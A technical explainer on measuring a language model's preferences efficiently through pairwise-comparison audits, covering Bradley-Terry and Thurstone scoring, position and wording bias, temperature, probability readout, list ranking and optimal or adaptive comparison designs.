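# Measuring a language model's preferences with fewer queries: adaptive comparison designs

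## What a preference audit estimates and what it costs

A preference audit is a series of questions that researchers put to a language model to learn which nationalities, public policies, tasks, world events or other things it favours over others. Asking the model directly is of limited use, because its answer may contradict its choices. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) notes that GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people above another's, while its choices over many pairs of outcomes imply that it does. Auditors therefore ask the model to choose between two items at a time and fit a ranking to the answers. The psychologist Louis Thurstone set out this idea for human judgements in 1927.

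Preference audits are hard to scale because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items, and each pair may need several questions. The number of questions needed depends on what the auditor wants to estimate.

### Forced choice and the preference probability

A forced choice gives the language model two items and requires it to name one. Each such request is a call. Mazeika and colleagues describe two states of the world, label them A and B, ask which one the model would prefer, and require a one-letter answer. Their 500 items range from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth.

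A single reply doesn't establish which of two items a language model prefers. Models usually sample their words at random, so the same prompt can produce A on one call and B on the next. Swapping the order of the items or rewording the question can also change the answer. The auditor therefore estimates a preference probability, pᵢⱼ, for each pair, which is the probability that the model picks item i over item j across repeated calls, both presentation orders and the chosen wordings. A pair with a probability close to one half is a near-tie.

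*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes the exhaustive way to estimate these probabilities. For every pair, a program writes one prompt for each combination of wording and order, calls the model M times on each prompt and adds one to the winner's count after each call. With two wordings and M = 5, one pair takes 2 × 2 × 5 = 20 calls. The program discards replies that name neither item. For such replies, Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, instead give each item half a vote, which moves the estimate towards a tie.

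### From choices to scores

A table of pairwise probabilities is not yet a ranking. The best-known way to get one is the Bradley-Terry model, which, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount, Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952. It gives each item i a score sᵢ and sets

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives 0.73, a lead of 2 gives 0.88 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Analysts therefore fix the zero by convention, often by making the scores sum to zero.

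The Thurstone model starts from a different picture. Each item has a utility that varies from call to call, following a normal distribution with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², and the language model picks whichever item has the higher utility at that moment. Hence

pᵢⱼ = Φ( (μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Mazeika and colleagues fit a separate variance for every item, so that an item can have a high mean and still draw erratic answers.

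A Bradley-Terry model reduces the number of quantities an audit has to estimate. Two hundred items have 19,900 preference probabilities, but the model has only 199 free parameters, one fewer than the number of items. It can therefore predict the answer even for a pair that nobody asked about. Fang and colleagues show that this requires a connected comparison graph, the network with items as points and a line between every two items that the auditor has compared. The model also assumes that one order fits all the answers, so no set of scores fits choices that run in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A). Maximum likelihood, the usual fitting method, looks for the scores that make the observed answers most probable, which gives an infinite score to an item that has won all its comparisons. Analysts avoid this with a penalty or a prior that pulls extreme scores back.

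The Borda score does without a model altogether. It is an item's average probability of being chosen against all other items:

Bᵢ = (sum of pᵢⱼ over all j other than i) / (n − 1).

Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, point out that under the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models, Borda scores rank items in the same order as the models' own scores. For Thurstone, this holds when all items have the same variance. If the variances differ, a high-variance item can have a lower Borda score than a low-variance item with a slightly lower mean, because the higher variance moves all its probabilities of winning closer to one half.

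The two orders can also differ when the choice depends on context that the analyst does not observe. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) builds on a theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues that in this case, a Bradley-Terry fit to uniformly drawn pairs ranks the items by Borda score rather than expected utility. An adaptive design uses earlier answers to choose the next pair, so it does not meet the theorem's condition that pairs be drawn uniformly.

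### What the auditor wants to know

An auditor who wants the full order has to determine which item is preferred in every pair of neighbours, and these pairs include the near-ties. If the majority of Q independent calls decides a pair with preference probability p, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, caps the chance of a wrong verdict at e^(−2Q(p − ½)²). By this bound, ten calls are enough to bring that chance down to 5% at p = 0.9. Halving the distance between p and one half quadruples the number of calls needed, from 150 at p = 0.6 to 600 at p = 0.55.

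Often only the extremes matter: the ten nationalities that the model values most, say, or the ten tasks it likes least. A near-tie between places 90 and 91 then costs nothing. Heckel and colleagues work out how much cheaper this is. To find the top k items, each item has to fall on the right side of one boundary, and its share of the bill is one over the squared gap between its Borda score and the score just across that boundary. The total number of comparisons is the sum of these shares, up to logarithmic factors. (The proof that no method can do much better assumes that no pair is close to certain.)

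If 200 items have evenly spaced Borda scores, every item in the full order is one step from its nearest neighbour, so the sum is 200 in units of one over the squared step. For the top ten, only the items around tenth place need many comparisons, and the sum falls to about 3.2, roughly sixty times less. An auditor can also settle for an approximately correct full ranking, for which *Approximate Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) presents an adaptive algorithm.

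Estimating the scores takes more queries than estimating the order. If the model picks item i over item j with probability 0.99, their Bradley-Terry scores differ by 4.6; at 0.999, they differ by 6.9. The order is the same in both cases, and in ten calls the model will most likely pick i every time in either case. To tell the two cases apart, the auditor needs either hundreds of calls on that pair or a chain of comparisons through items in between, where the scores are closer.

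Hardest of all are ratios between scores, the "exchange rates" that drew attention to this kind of audit. Mazeika and colleagues wrote items of the form "N units of X", such as a number of lives saved in a given country, and fitted to each X a curve

U(N) = a ln N + b.

Setting two such curves equal shows how many lives in one country the model would trade for one life in another. For GPT-4o, they reported roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. If the two curves share the slope a, the exchange rate is e^((b₁ − b₂)/a), so any error in the utilities enters the exponent.

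In Zhou and Ackerman's rankings, DeepSeek V3.2 has a fitted utility of 2.49 for saving 1,000 Christians and −2.57 for saving one. A logarithmic curve through these two points has a ≈ 0.73. At that value, an error of 0.3 in b₁ − b₂ shifts the exchange rate by a factor of 1.5, even though 0.3 is small compared with the five-unit gap between the two utilities. Each country also needs several quantities to fit its curve, so at five per country, 200 items cover only 40 countries.

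### Measures of success

Kendall's tau compares two orders of the same items. It is the number of pairs that both orders rank the same way, minus the number they rank in opposite ways, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical orders score 1, reversed orders score −1, and unrelated orders score near 0. Even a tau of 0.9 can leave many disagreements. With 200 items, the two orders would still rank 995 of the 19,900 pairs in opposite ways. Tau also requires a reference order, which researchers have only in a simulation or after an exhaustive audit.

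Held-out pair accuracy needs no reference. The analyst sets some pairs aside, fits the scores to the rest, and counts how often the language model picked the higher-scoring item in the pairs set aside. Zhou and Ackerman did this for seven models and four sets of 136 to 168 outcomes, holding out 5% of the pairs each time. Accuracy averaged 0.944 and never fell below 0.889.

Held-out accuracy depends heavily on the items. Near-ties lower it because no ranking can reliably predict a nearly random choice, while pairs with a clear favorite raise it. This probably explains why Zhou and Ackerman's religion set, whose items differ up to a thousandfold in the number of people saved, reached 0.986 while their policy set reached 0.921. Comparing two designs by held-out accuracy is fair only if both are tested on the same held-out pairs.

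An accurate ranking of a model's stated choices may not predict its behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman told models that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their essay, abstract, incident report or translation won a contest. Blind judges preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome over that done for a low-ranked one in 51.2% of decided cases, no better than chance, while work done after the model was simply urged to do well won 76.8%. But in *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found that several models, when asked to choose at random between two leisure activities for a user, leaned towards the one they had said they preferred.

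### The cost of asking everything

There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n items, so doubling the items roughly quadruples the pairs. The total number of calls needed to compare every pair is the number of pairs times the calls per pair.

*How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) compares every possible pair of 144 short scenarios about an AI tutor. Autenrieth wrote three scenarios for each of 48 teaching principles that a panel of experts had rated, one that follows the principle, one neutral and one that contradicts it. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 answered each of the 10,296 pairs ten times, five times in each presentation order, for a total of 102,960 calls. A tutor that adapts automatically to a pupil's visual impairment ranked highest, and one that portrays Western culture as superior ranked lowest. A Thurstone model fitted to all the pairs reproduced the direction of 9,554 of them,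 or 92.79%, which is a measure of fit and not held-out accuracy.

In 7,606 pairs, 74% of the total, one scenario won all ten times. Nine in ten of the 76,060 calls made for these pairs therefore only repeated the first result, though nobody could have known that beforehand. Another 1,018 pairs ended five to five. For these, ten calls were too few to distinguish a true tie from a slight preference, and a model that always picks the first option would produce the same score. A fixed design sets all pairs and repetitions in advance, so it uses ten calls for every pair, however clear the preference.

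An audit of 200 items has 19,900 pairs, so comparing every pair ten times takes 199,000 calls. Information theory gives a lower bound for any method. The items can be ordered in 200! ways (200 × 199 × … × 1), and one answer, even a perfectly reliable one, can at best halve the number of orders still possible. Narrowing these to a single order takes at least log₂(200!) ≈ 1,245.4 halvings, so no method can guarantee the full order with fewer than 1,246 comparisons.

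The exhaustive audit thus uses about 160 times the minimum number of calls. A factor of 10 comes from repeating calls, and the other factor of 16 comes from asking about pairs whose answers already follow from other pairs. For example, if the model picks Norway over Peru and Peru over Chad, a consistent order implies that it would pick Norway over Chad.

An audit of a real model will need more than 1,246 calls, because the model's answers are noisy and a noisy answer carries less than one bit. If the model chose the same item nine times out of ten for every pair, each call would carry at most 0.53 of a bit and the minimum would rise to about 2,350 calls. If it chose the same item three times out of four, the minimum would be about 6,600, still a thirtieth of 199,000. The minimum is lower for an auditor who wants only the top ten items, in any order. With noise-free answers, that takes at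 least 190 comparisons, since each of the other 190 items has to lose at least once.

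## Getting a reliable answer to one comparison

The exhaustive audit calls the model ten times per pair, so it makes ten times as many calls as it would if it asked about each pair once. Whether an auditor needs all ten depends on what makes the answers vary. Some of the variation comes from the model's random choice of words, and some from how the auditor presents the question.

### Wording, labels and unusable answers

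Mazeika and colleagues use one basic wording for their forced choice. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* uses two phrasings for each task, each with and without a role, such as "professional comedian" for comparing jokes.

It also replaces A and B with random letters, because a model may favour a letter regardless of which item it labels. The published algorithm draws the letters once per pair, so each item keeps its letter in both presentation orders. Any bias towards a letter therefore stays in the pair's estimate and averages out only over many pairs. Drawing new letters for every call would remove this bias within the pair. With fixed labels, A always labels the first item shown, so swapping the items cancels both letter bias and position bias.

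Some replies name neither item, and discarding them can bring back a bias that swapping the order should have removed. Suppose a model picks the first item whenever it names one, and the auditor makes five calls in each order. If all five replies are usable with item i first but only two with item j first, i wins five of the seven usable replies, or 71%. Averaging i's shares from the two orders (100% and 0%) gives 50%.

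Models also sometimes state that they are picking at random, especially in ethical dilemmas. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* allows for this by adding a share α of purely random choices to the Bradley-Terry model:

pᵢⱼ = α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ)).

With α = 0.2, even an item with a very large lead wins only 90% of calls, so an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit would estimate that lead at just 2.2.

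Handling failed replies poorly can make a model seem more sensitive to wording than it is. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, tried five wordings on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. One wording didn't include an instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies to it broke off early. Without that wording, prompts accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the estimated score. Including it and marking the broken replies as wrong would have raised the figure to 70%. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that much of the prompt sensitivity in published benchmarks also comes from how answers are scored. When a language model judged the answers of two older models, the standard deviation of the older models' accuracy across paraphrases was below 0.02.

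### Presentation order

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o answers A when asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, whichever option comes first. It picks the money in both orders when the amount is $10,000, and the car in both when it is $1,000. They conclude that the model expresses indifference by always picking A when the prompt forces a choice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to answer B in such cases. Averaging the two orders turns either pattern into a probability of one half. Across a wide range of models, utilities fitted to averaged answers predicted held-out choices markedly better than utilities fitted without averaging.

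This is a good reason to average over the two orders, but weaker evidence that the model is indifferent, because a constant pull towards one position would produce the same pattern. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) adds such a pull, b, to the Bradley-Terry model. Item i's probability of winning is the logistic function of sᵢ − sⱼ + b when i comes first, and of sᵢ − sⱼ − b when it comes second. If b exceeds the gap between the two scores, whichever item comes first is more likely to win, even though the model prefers one of them.

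If the gap is 1 and b = 2, item i wins 95% of calls when it comes first and 27% when it comes second, so an auditor who asks in only one order could reach either verdict. The average, 61%, correctly puts i ahead, but it is lower than the 73% that i would win without position bias. Under this model, averaging never reverses a pair, so it preserves the ranking. However, it shrinks gaps unevenly, turning a gap of 1 into 0.45 and a gap of 4 into 2.74, which may distort exchange rates.

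Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities avoids the shrinkage. *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) proves this for biases that add to the log-odds. In the example, the log-odds are 3 and −1, and their average is 1. This method requires the probabilities themselves, because log-odds estimated from win counts can be infinite, as they are for five wins in five calls. An auditor who has only win counts can instead fit the bias b together with the scores.

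Fitting b could also halve the number of queries, because each pair then needs to appear in only one order. Cai and colleagues prove that this works if the comparison graph is connected and contains a loop in which the number of steps from a first-shown item to a second-shown one differs from the number in the opposite direction. Any loop of three items meets this condition, because three is odd. A design that always shows a familiar reference item first and a new item second fails, because a preference for the reference items would produce the same answers as a bias towards the first position.

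The saving depends on b being the same for every pair, and position can matter much more for some items than for others. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed models' choices between product descriptions. Position decided Llama 3.1 70B's choice in 72% of cases involving its own descriptions, compared with 26% for descriptions by other models. The model chose its own descriptions in 83% of the cases where its choice was the same in both orders, but in 63% of all trials. Asking in both orders is safer when the auditor has enough queries.

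Recording the two orders separately also helps, because only the separate counts show whether a five-to-five result comes from position bias or random picking. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) reports its ranking with a list of the pairs whose verdict changes with the order. It counts both orders of a pair as one observation, because treating them as independent would double the apparent sample size.

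### How far the format changes the result

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that small format changes can outweigh the differences an audit is meant to detect. They put 180 opinion questions to five models, reversed the order of the answer options, and asked for either an option's number or its full text. These changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114 on a 0-to-1 scale, the standard deviation between countries in the human survey data. In another test, the models rated cover letters written in contrasting cultural styles. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results for three of six cultural dimensions.

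A retest of the claim that GPT-4o values lives differently by country used all pairs of 11 countries. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, the model favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale, it chose the midpoint, "No preference", for every pair.

However, the forced-choice ranking is not simply an artefact of position. Khan and colleagues asked about every pair in both orders, so a model that expressed indifference by always picking one position would have given every country the same average, and GPT-4o's averages differed. GPT-4o leans towards some countries when the prompt forces a choice, but the leaning disappears when the prompt offers a neutral answer. A forced-choice audit measures that leaning, which is narrower than how the model values lives.

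Mazeika and colleagues report much more stability. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, utilities correlated strongly across seven languages and across changes to punctuation, spelling, question wording, and labels. They also correlated strongly when long stretches of unrelated software code preceded the question. But all these variants forced a choice between two options, and removing the forced choice had the largest effect in the country test.

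A high correlation can also hide reversals among items that are close together. Suppose the utilities have a standard deviation of 1, and each wording shifts every utility by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2. Utilities from two wordings will correlate at 0.96, yet two items 0.2 apart will swap places under about one wording in four. (Prompts do not cause every inconsistency: *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* still found circular choices after fixing both wording and order.)

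### Repeating a pair or asking a new one

The auditor has to divide a limited number of calls between repeats, new wordings and new pairs. For a single pair, let the probability of choosing item i vary between prompts with variance B, and let the answers to any one prompt vary with average variance W. With V randomly chosen prompts and R calls to each, the variance of the estimated preference probability is

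B / V + W / (V × R).

More repeats shrink only the second term. Messing gives a longer formula of this type, with further terms for items, models and temperature.

Suppose the preference probability averages 0.6 across prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.15, so B = 0.0225. A single answer to a randomly chosen prompt has variance 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so W = 0.24 − 0.0225 = 0.2175.

| Prompts | Calls per prompt | Total calls | Standard error |
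|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.11 |

Twenty calls spread over twenty prompts do better than a hundred calls to one prompt.

New pairs have a similar advantage over repeats. An auditor rarely needs the exact probability for one pair, since an item's score depends on all its comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a call about a new pair gives as much information as a repeat if the score gap is the same, and it also helps average out quirks of the first pair. In Messing's MMLU experiment, asking each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as spending the same budget first on more questions and then on more wordings. With one call in each order, the exhaustive audit of 200 items takes 39,800 calls instead of 199,000.

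The balance between the two kinds of noise varies by task. When models were asked to invent uses for plastic bottles, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributed between 10.56% and 33.70% of the variance to repeated calls with the same prompt. An auditor can measure the balance in a pilot, but only by repeating some prompts. *Brittlebench* (2026) ran each prompt once per question, so it could not separate random variation between runs from the effect of the prompt. A pilot with 100 pairs, four wordings, both orders and three repeats takes 2,400 calls. The auditor can then use a fixed number of wordings or choose each new wording based on earlier answers.

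### Temperature and persistent noise

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word. At temperature 1 the model samples from the probabilities it assigns to each word, and at temperature 0 it always picks the most probable word. If a model gives option A a probability of 0.51, ten calls at temperature 0 will all return A. Those ten calls give no more information than one, so an auditor who treats them as independent will mistake a near-tie for a strong preference.

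Identical calls at temperature 0 can still produce different outputs. Messing cites work in which the computing infrastructure alone made accuracy vary with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points. Because this variation comes from the machines, repeating calls at temperature 0 is no substitute for sampling from the model's own probabilities.

Most theory of ranking from noisy comparisons assumes that the noise in each call is independent. Heckel and colleagues' results on finding the top items rest on this assumption, as does the Hoeffding bound on majority votes. Noise is persistent if it recurs whenever the auditor repeats a prompt, so repeating the prompt cannot average it out. Practically all the noise is persistent at temperature 0, and the part that comes from the prompt is still persistent at temperature 1. If item i wins 60% of calls across all wordings but only 30%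 under the wording in use, more calls with that wording make the auditor more confident in the wrong answer.

If the auditor draws the wording, labels and order at random for every call, the calls are independent again. Each call then favours item i with probability pᵢⱼ, and the theory applies, but its guarantees cover only the set of prompts the auditor draws from. For example, four wordings in two orders make eight prompts. At temperature 0, once all eight have run, more calls add no information about that pair.

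Temperature also sets the scale of the scores. For a one-letter answer, halving the temperature doubles the log-odds of A over B, and so doubles the score gaps in a Bradley-Terry model without position bias, but the order of the items stays the same. This may partly explain why Mazeika and colleagues found correlations above 0.99 between mean utilities at different temperatures, since correlation does not depend on scale. Raw score gaps do, so they are not comparable between audits at different temperatures.

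### Reading the probabilities directly

Before a model picks a word, it computes a probability for every candidate. An auditor who can see these probabilities can divide the probability of A by the combined probability of A and B. This takes one call and gives the same result as endlessly repeating the prompt at temperature 1, so the second term in the variance formula disappears. In the example above, reading the probabilities once for each of four prompts gives a standard error of 0.075, compared with 0.13 for twenty sampled answers. The auditor can also tell 0.99 from 0.999 without making hundreds of calls.

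In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) presented the two choices in both orders to Llama and Qwen models with downloadable weights, then averaged each choice's probability across the two orders. They caution that models often put nearly all the probability on their top answer. Small differences near certainty can then dominate the scores, because on the log-odds scale moving from 0.999 to 0.9999 counts as much as moving from 0.5 to 0.91.

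The method works only if the auditor can run the model or the provider returns the probabilities, and not all providers do. It also works poorly for models that reason before they answer. The probability of A at the end of a chain of reasoning depends on what the model has just written, and that text may already contain the verdict. To estimate the preference probability, the auditor has to sample several chains, so the method no longer avoids repeated queries.

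Output probabilities might make pairwise comparisons unnecessary. Licht and colleagues also had models rate single texts from 1 to 9, then averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by its probability. These ratings matched human comparisons at least as well as the models' pairwise choices did. Rating 200 items this way would take 200 calls per wording. But the models were rating features of texts, such as the negativity of campaign advertisements, and the result may not carry over to preferences. In the cover-letter test by Khan and colleagues, separate ratings and direct comparisons gave significantly different results for three of the six cultural dimensions.

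### Ranking several items in one call

An auditor can also ask the model to rank a whole list. A ranking of ten items implies the results of 45 pairwise comparisons. Haak and Schaer (2025), in *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification*, tested this by ranking texts according to how biased their language is. They first simulated 1,000 texts and an annotator who makes more mistakes on close pairs and consistently misjudges some texts. Because longer prompts cost more, they counted ranking a list of ten as five pairwise calls.

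GPT-5-nano then compared 3,673 news-article sentences that experts had labelled as biased or unbiased. The accuracy figures below show how often the sign of a sentence's Bradley-Terry score matched the experts' label.

| | Pairs, 24 rounds | Lists of ten, 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Calls in the simulation | 12,000 | 300 |
| Cost in pairwise calls | 12,000 | 1,500 |
| Comparisons made or implied | 12,000 | 13,500 |
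| Rank correlation with the true order | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Accuracy on real sentences | 0.796 | 0.784 |

Lists thus gave results close to those from pairs at an eighth of the cost. However, the test on real sentences is coarse because it checks only which side of a threshold each sentence falls on. Haak and Schaer also used only one wording for each task.

A comparison implied by a ranking provides less information than one asked separately. In the simulations, lists generally did worse than pairs for the same number of comparisons. A ranking of ten items implies 45 comparisons but can carry at most log₂(10!) ≈ 21.8 bits, less than half of what 45 independent answers could. An analyst who treats all 45 as independent will overstate the precision of the scores. A single ranking also can't show a circular preference, because a list always has a first and a last item.

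The simulated annotator had no position bias, but a real model's preferences may depend on where items appear in the list. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) measures this bias by shuffling the list repeatedly and recording whether each item falls near the beginning, middle or end. For each pair, it compares the probability of preferring one item over the other across these placements and subtracts the lowest value from the highest.

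Correcting position bias takes two calls for a pair, one in each order, but ten for a list of ten, which must be rotated to put every item in every place. Full correction would bring the simulated designs to 15,000 calls for lists and 24,000 for pairs, reducing the advantage of lists from a factor of 8 to 1.6. Shuffling each list once requires no extra calls, but with three rounds an item appears in at most three of the ten places.

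## Choosing pairs by the information they carry

An auditor who cannot ask about all 19,900 pairs has to decide which ones to leave out. If a language model picks one item over another 98 times out of 100, the next answer will almost certainly favor the same item. An answer about two items with similar scores could go either way, so it shifts the estimates more. Statisticians measure how informative an answer is with Fisher information, which is how much one observation is expected to narrow the estimate of an unknown quantity.

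### The information in one comparison

Let d be the gap sᵢ − sⱼ between two Bradley-Terry scores, and p the probability that the language model picks item i. Let y be 1 if it picks i and 0 if it picks j. The logarithm of the probability of the observed answer is

y·d − ln(1 + e^d).

The slope of this expression in d is y − p, and the slope of that slope is −p(1 − p). Fisher information is this second slope with its sign reversed, averaged over the possible answers. Since y has dropped out, there is nothing to average, and the information in one call is

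I(d) = p(1 − p).

The information from independent calls adds up, so after n calls the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly 1/√(n·p(1 − p)).

| Score gap | Preference probability | Information per call | Standard error after 100 calls | Calls for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.20 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 0.23 | 127 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 0.31 | 238 |
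| 3 | 0.95 | 0.045 | 0.47 | 553 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.75 | 1,415 |

The last row is optimistic because, at a gap of 4, the weaker item has a 16% chance of winning none of 100 calls. The maximum likelihood estimate of the gap is then infinite.

Near-ties thus carry the most information about the size of a gap, but finding out which item is ahead still takes many calls. By the normal approximation, which is less cautious than Hoeffding's inequality, getting the order right with 95% probability takes about 2.7/(d²·p(1 − p)) calls, or 7 calls at a gap of 2 and 273 at a gap of 0.2. An auditor should seek out close pairs to estimate the scores, but can leave many of them unresolved if a rough order is enough.

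Position bias changes which calls are informative. If the language model favours the first item with a bias of b = 2, it picks the first of two equally scored items with probability 0.88, and the call carries 0.105 units of information instead of 0.25. The most informative call then compares two items whose scores differ by 2, with the weaker one shown first, because the gap and the bias cancel. Random replies reduce information proportionally more for lopsided pairs. If a fifth of replies are random, the information falls from 0.25 to 0.16 at a gap of 0, but from 0.018 to 0.002 at a gap of 4.

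### Adding up a whole design

To judge a design for all items at once, the auditor adds up the information from all calls in a matrix with one row and one column per item. A call about items i and j adds p(1 − p) to the diagonal entries of i and j and subtracts it from entries (i, j) and (j, i). Röttger, Kahle and Schwabe (2022), in *Optimal Designs for Discrete Choice Models via Graph Laplacians*, use the fact that this matrix is the Laplacian of the comparison graph, in which the line between i and j has weight nᵢⱼ·pᵢⱼ(1 − pᵢⱼ), where nᵢⱼ is the number of calls about that pair.

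Only score differences matter, so every row of the Laplacian sums to zero and the matrix has no inverse. The analyst therefore fixes one score at zero and deletes its row and column. The inverse of the remaining matrix gives the approximate variances and covariances of the fitted scores.

The matrix is easier to picture as an electrical network in which each line is a resistor that conducts in proportion to its weight. The variance of the estimated gap between two items then equals the resistance between them. Variances add along a single chain of comparisons, and every extra route between two items lowers the variance.

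A design that is good for one pair of items may be poor for another, so the auditor needs a single number to compare designs. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* course slides list the three usual criteria.

| Criterion | The best design has | Suits an audit that reports |
|---|---|---|
| D-optimality | the largest determinant of the information matrix | all the scores jointly |
| A-optimality | the smallest average variance | a table of scores with error bars |
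| E-optimality | the largest minimum eigenvalue | comparisons, such as between groups of items, that readers may choose later |

D-optimality minimises the volume of the joint confidence region, and its choice of design doesn't depend on which item's score is fixed at zero. A-optimality, applied to scores that sum to zero, minimises the average variance of the estimated score gaps across all pairs. E-optimality maximises the smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix, excluding the one that is always zero, which minimises the variance of the combination of scores that the design estimates worst.

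None of the three is designed to produce a ranking. If the goal is to find a top ten, the work of Heckel and colleagues suggests concentrating calls on items near tenth place. To estimate a single exchange rate, the auditor would minimise the variance of the one difference in the formula.

The determinant can also be computed from the comparison graph's spanning trees, which are sets of lines that connect all the items without forming a loop. By a theorem of Kirchhoff's, multiplying the weights of the lines in each tree and then adding up the products gives the determinant. A disconnected graph has no spanning trees, so its determinant is zero. This is another way to see why Bradley-Terry scores require a connected graph.

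### A path, a star and all pairs

Suppose an auditor can make 120 calls to compare four items. A path compares each item only with the next and uses 40 calls for each of its three pairs. A star compares one central item with each of the others, also with 40 calls per pair. The third design compares all six pairs, with 20 calls each. In the lower half of the table, the path follows the order of the scores, and the item with score 2 is the centre of the star.

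| True scores | Design | Determinant | Average variance of a gap | Minimum eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | Path | 1,000 | 0.17 | 5.9 |
| | Star | 1,000 | 0.15 | 10.0 |
| | All pairs | 2,000 | 0.10 | 20.0 |
| 0, 2, 4, 6 | Path | 74 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| | Star | 12 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| | All pairs | 17 | 0.58 | 1.9 |

When the scores are equal, each link in the path has a weight of 40 × 0.25 = 10 and a variance of 0.1, so the gap between the two ends has a variance of 0.3. Comparing all pairs halves the weight of each link to 5, but four items have 16 spanning trees, whose weight products sum to 16 × 5³ = 2,000. Indirect comparisons through the other items reduce the variance of every gap to 0.1.

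When the scores are 0, 2, 4 and 6, the path design does better than the all-pairs design on all three criteria. A call comparing the items scored 0 and 6 carries only 0.0025 units of information, so the 20 calls that the all-pairs design uses on them are almost wasted. The path design estimates the gap between these two items with a variance of 0.71, against 0.96 for all pairs, even though it never compares them directly. The all-pairs design would need 1.63 times as many calls to match the path design's determinant.

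Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe (2019), in *The Semi-Algebraic Geometry of Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Model*, consider saturated designs, which use as few pairs as possible (n − 1 for n items). They prove that a saturated design can be D-optimal only if its pairs form a path and each pair gets the same number of calls. A star, which compares every item with one fixed reference item, is therefore never D-optimal for four or more items, whatever the scores. This counts against using a star, though it is common practice, at least for an auditor who wants precise scores for the whole list.

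A path is D-optimal if, for every pair it leaves out, one direct call on that pair would leave at least as much variance in the estimated gap as one call on each link of the path between the two items. When neighbouring items are 2 apart, a direct call on two items 4 apart leaves a variance of 57, while one call on each of the two links between them leaves 19. For evenly spaced items, the condition holds when neighbours are at least 1.06 apart, which means the better of two neighbours wins at least about 74% of calls.

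As scores go from equal to widely spaced, the best design drops pairs one at a time. Kahle and colleagues show this for four items with scores in the proportions 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.25, which they scale up together. The best design uses all six pairs until the third item's score reaches about 1.4, then five pairs, then four from about 2.1, and three from about 2.9. As the scale grows without limit, the number of observations needed when every pair gets equal weight approaches twice the number needed by the best design. In simulations with randomly drawn scores, Röttger and colleagues also found that the best design used fewer pairs and equal weights became less efficient as the scores varied more.

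A path, which compares only neighbours, is optimal only when neighbours are much further apart than they are likely to be in an audit of 200 items. If the scores are spread evenly over six units, neighbours are just 0.03 apart. With 39,800 calls, a path gives each of its 199 links 200 calls, so each link's estimate has a variance of 0.02. These variances add up to 3.98, so the estimated gap between the first and last items has a standard error of 2.0. Spreading the same calls over every pair, two calls each, reduces that standard error to about 0.25.

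### Designing without knowing the scores

As the example shows, the best design depends on the scores the auditor is trying to measure. Statisticians call such a design locally optimal, because it is best only for one set of true scores.

Kahle and colleagues suggest using a screening round of comparisons to get rough scores, then choosing a design for the second round that suits those scores. Weighting all pairs equally is a sensible start, since it is close to optimal when the scores differ little. In the audit of 200 items, a screening round of 2,000 calls about random pairs puts each item in 20 comparisons. With scores spread over six units, each score has a standard error of about 0.6, which is small enough to tell which pairs are several units apart.

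A sequential design goes further and re-estimates the scores after every answer, or every few answers, before choosing the next pair. (Letting answers steer the pairing can itself bias the estimates.) For D-optimality the choice is simple to compute. If v is the current variance of the gap between items i and j, one more call about them raises the logarithm of the determinant by

ln(1 + p(1 − p)·v),

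as Stanford's slides derive. The value of a pair thus depends on how unpredictable the language model's answer is and on how little the auditor knows about the gap. Take a near-tie that the auditor has already asked about 100 times, so that v = 0.04. Another call about it gains 0.01. A call about a pair 2 apart with v = 1 gains 0.10, ten times as much, even though it carries less than half the Fisher information.

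A design is D-optimal when the same product, p(1 − p)·v, is equal for all the pairs in use and no larger for any other pair. Always choosing the pair with the largest product moves the design towards that balance. It also keeps the sequential design from comparing only neighbours, because the variance between items far apart on the chain builds up until a direct comparison, or a shortcut, becomes worthwhile.

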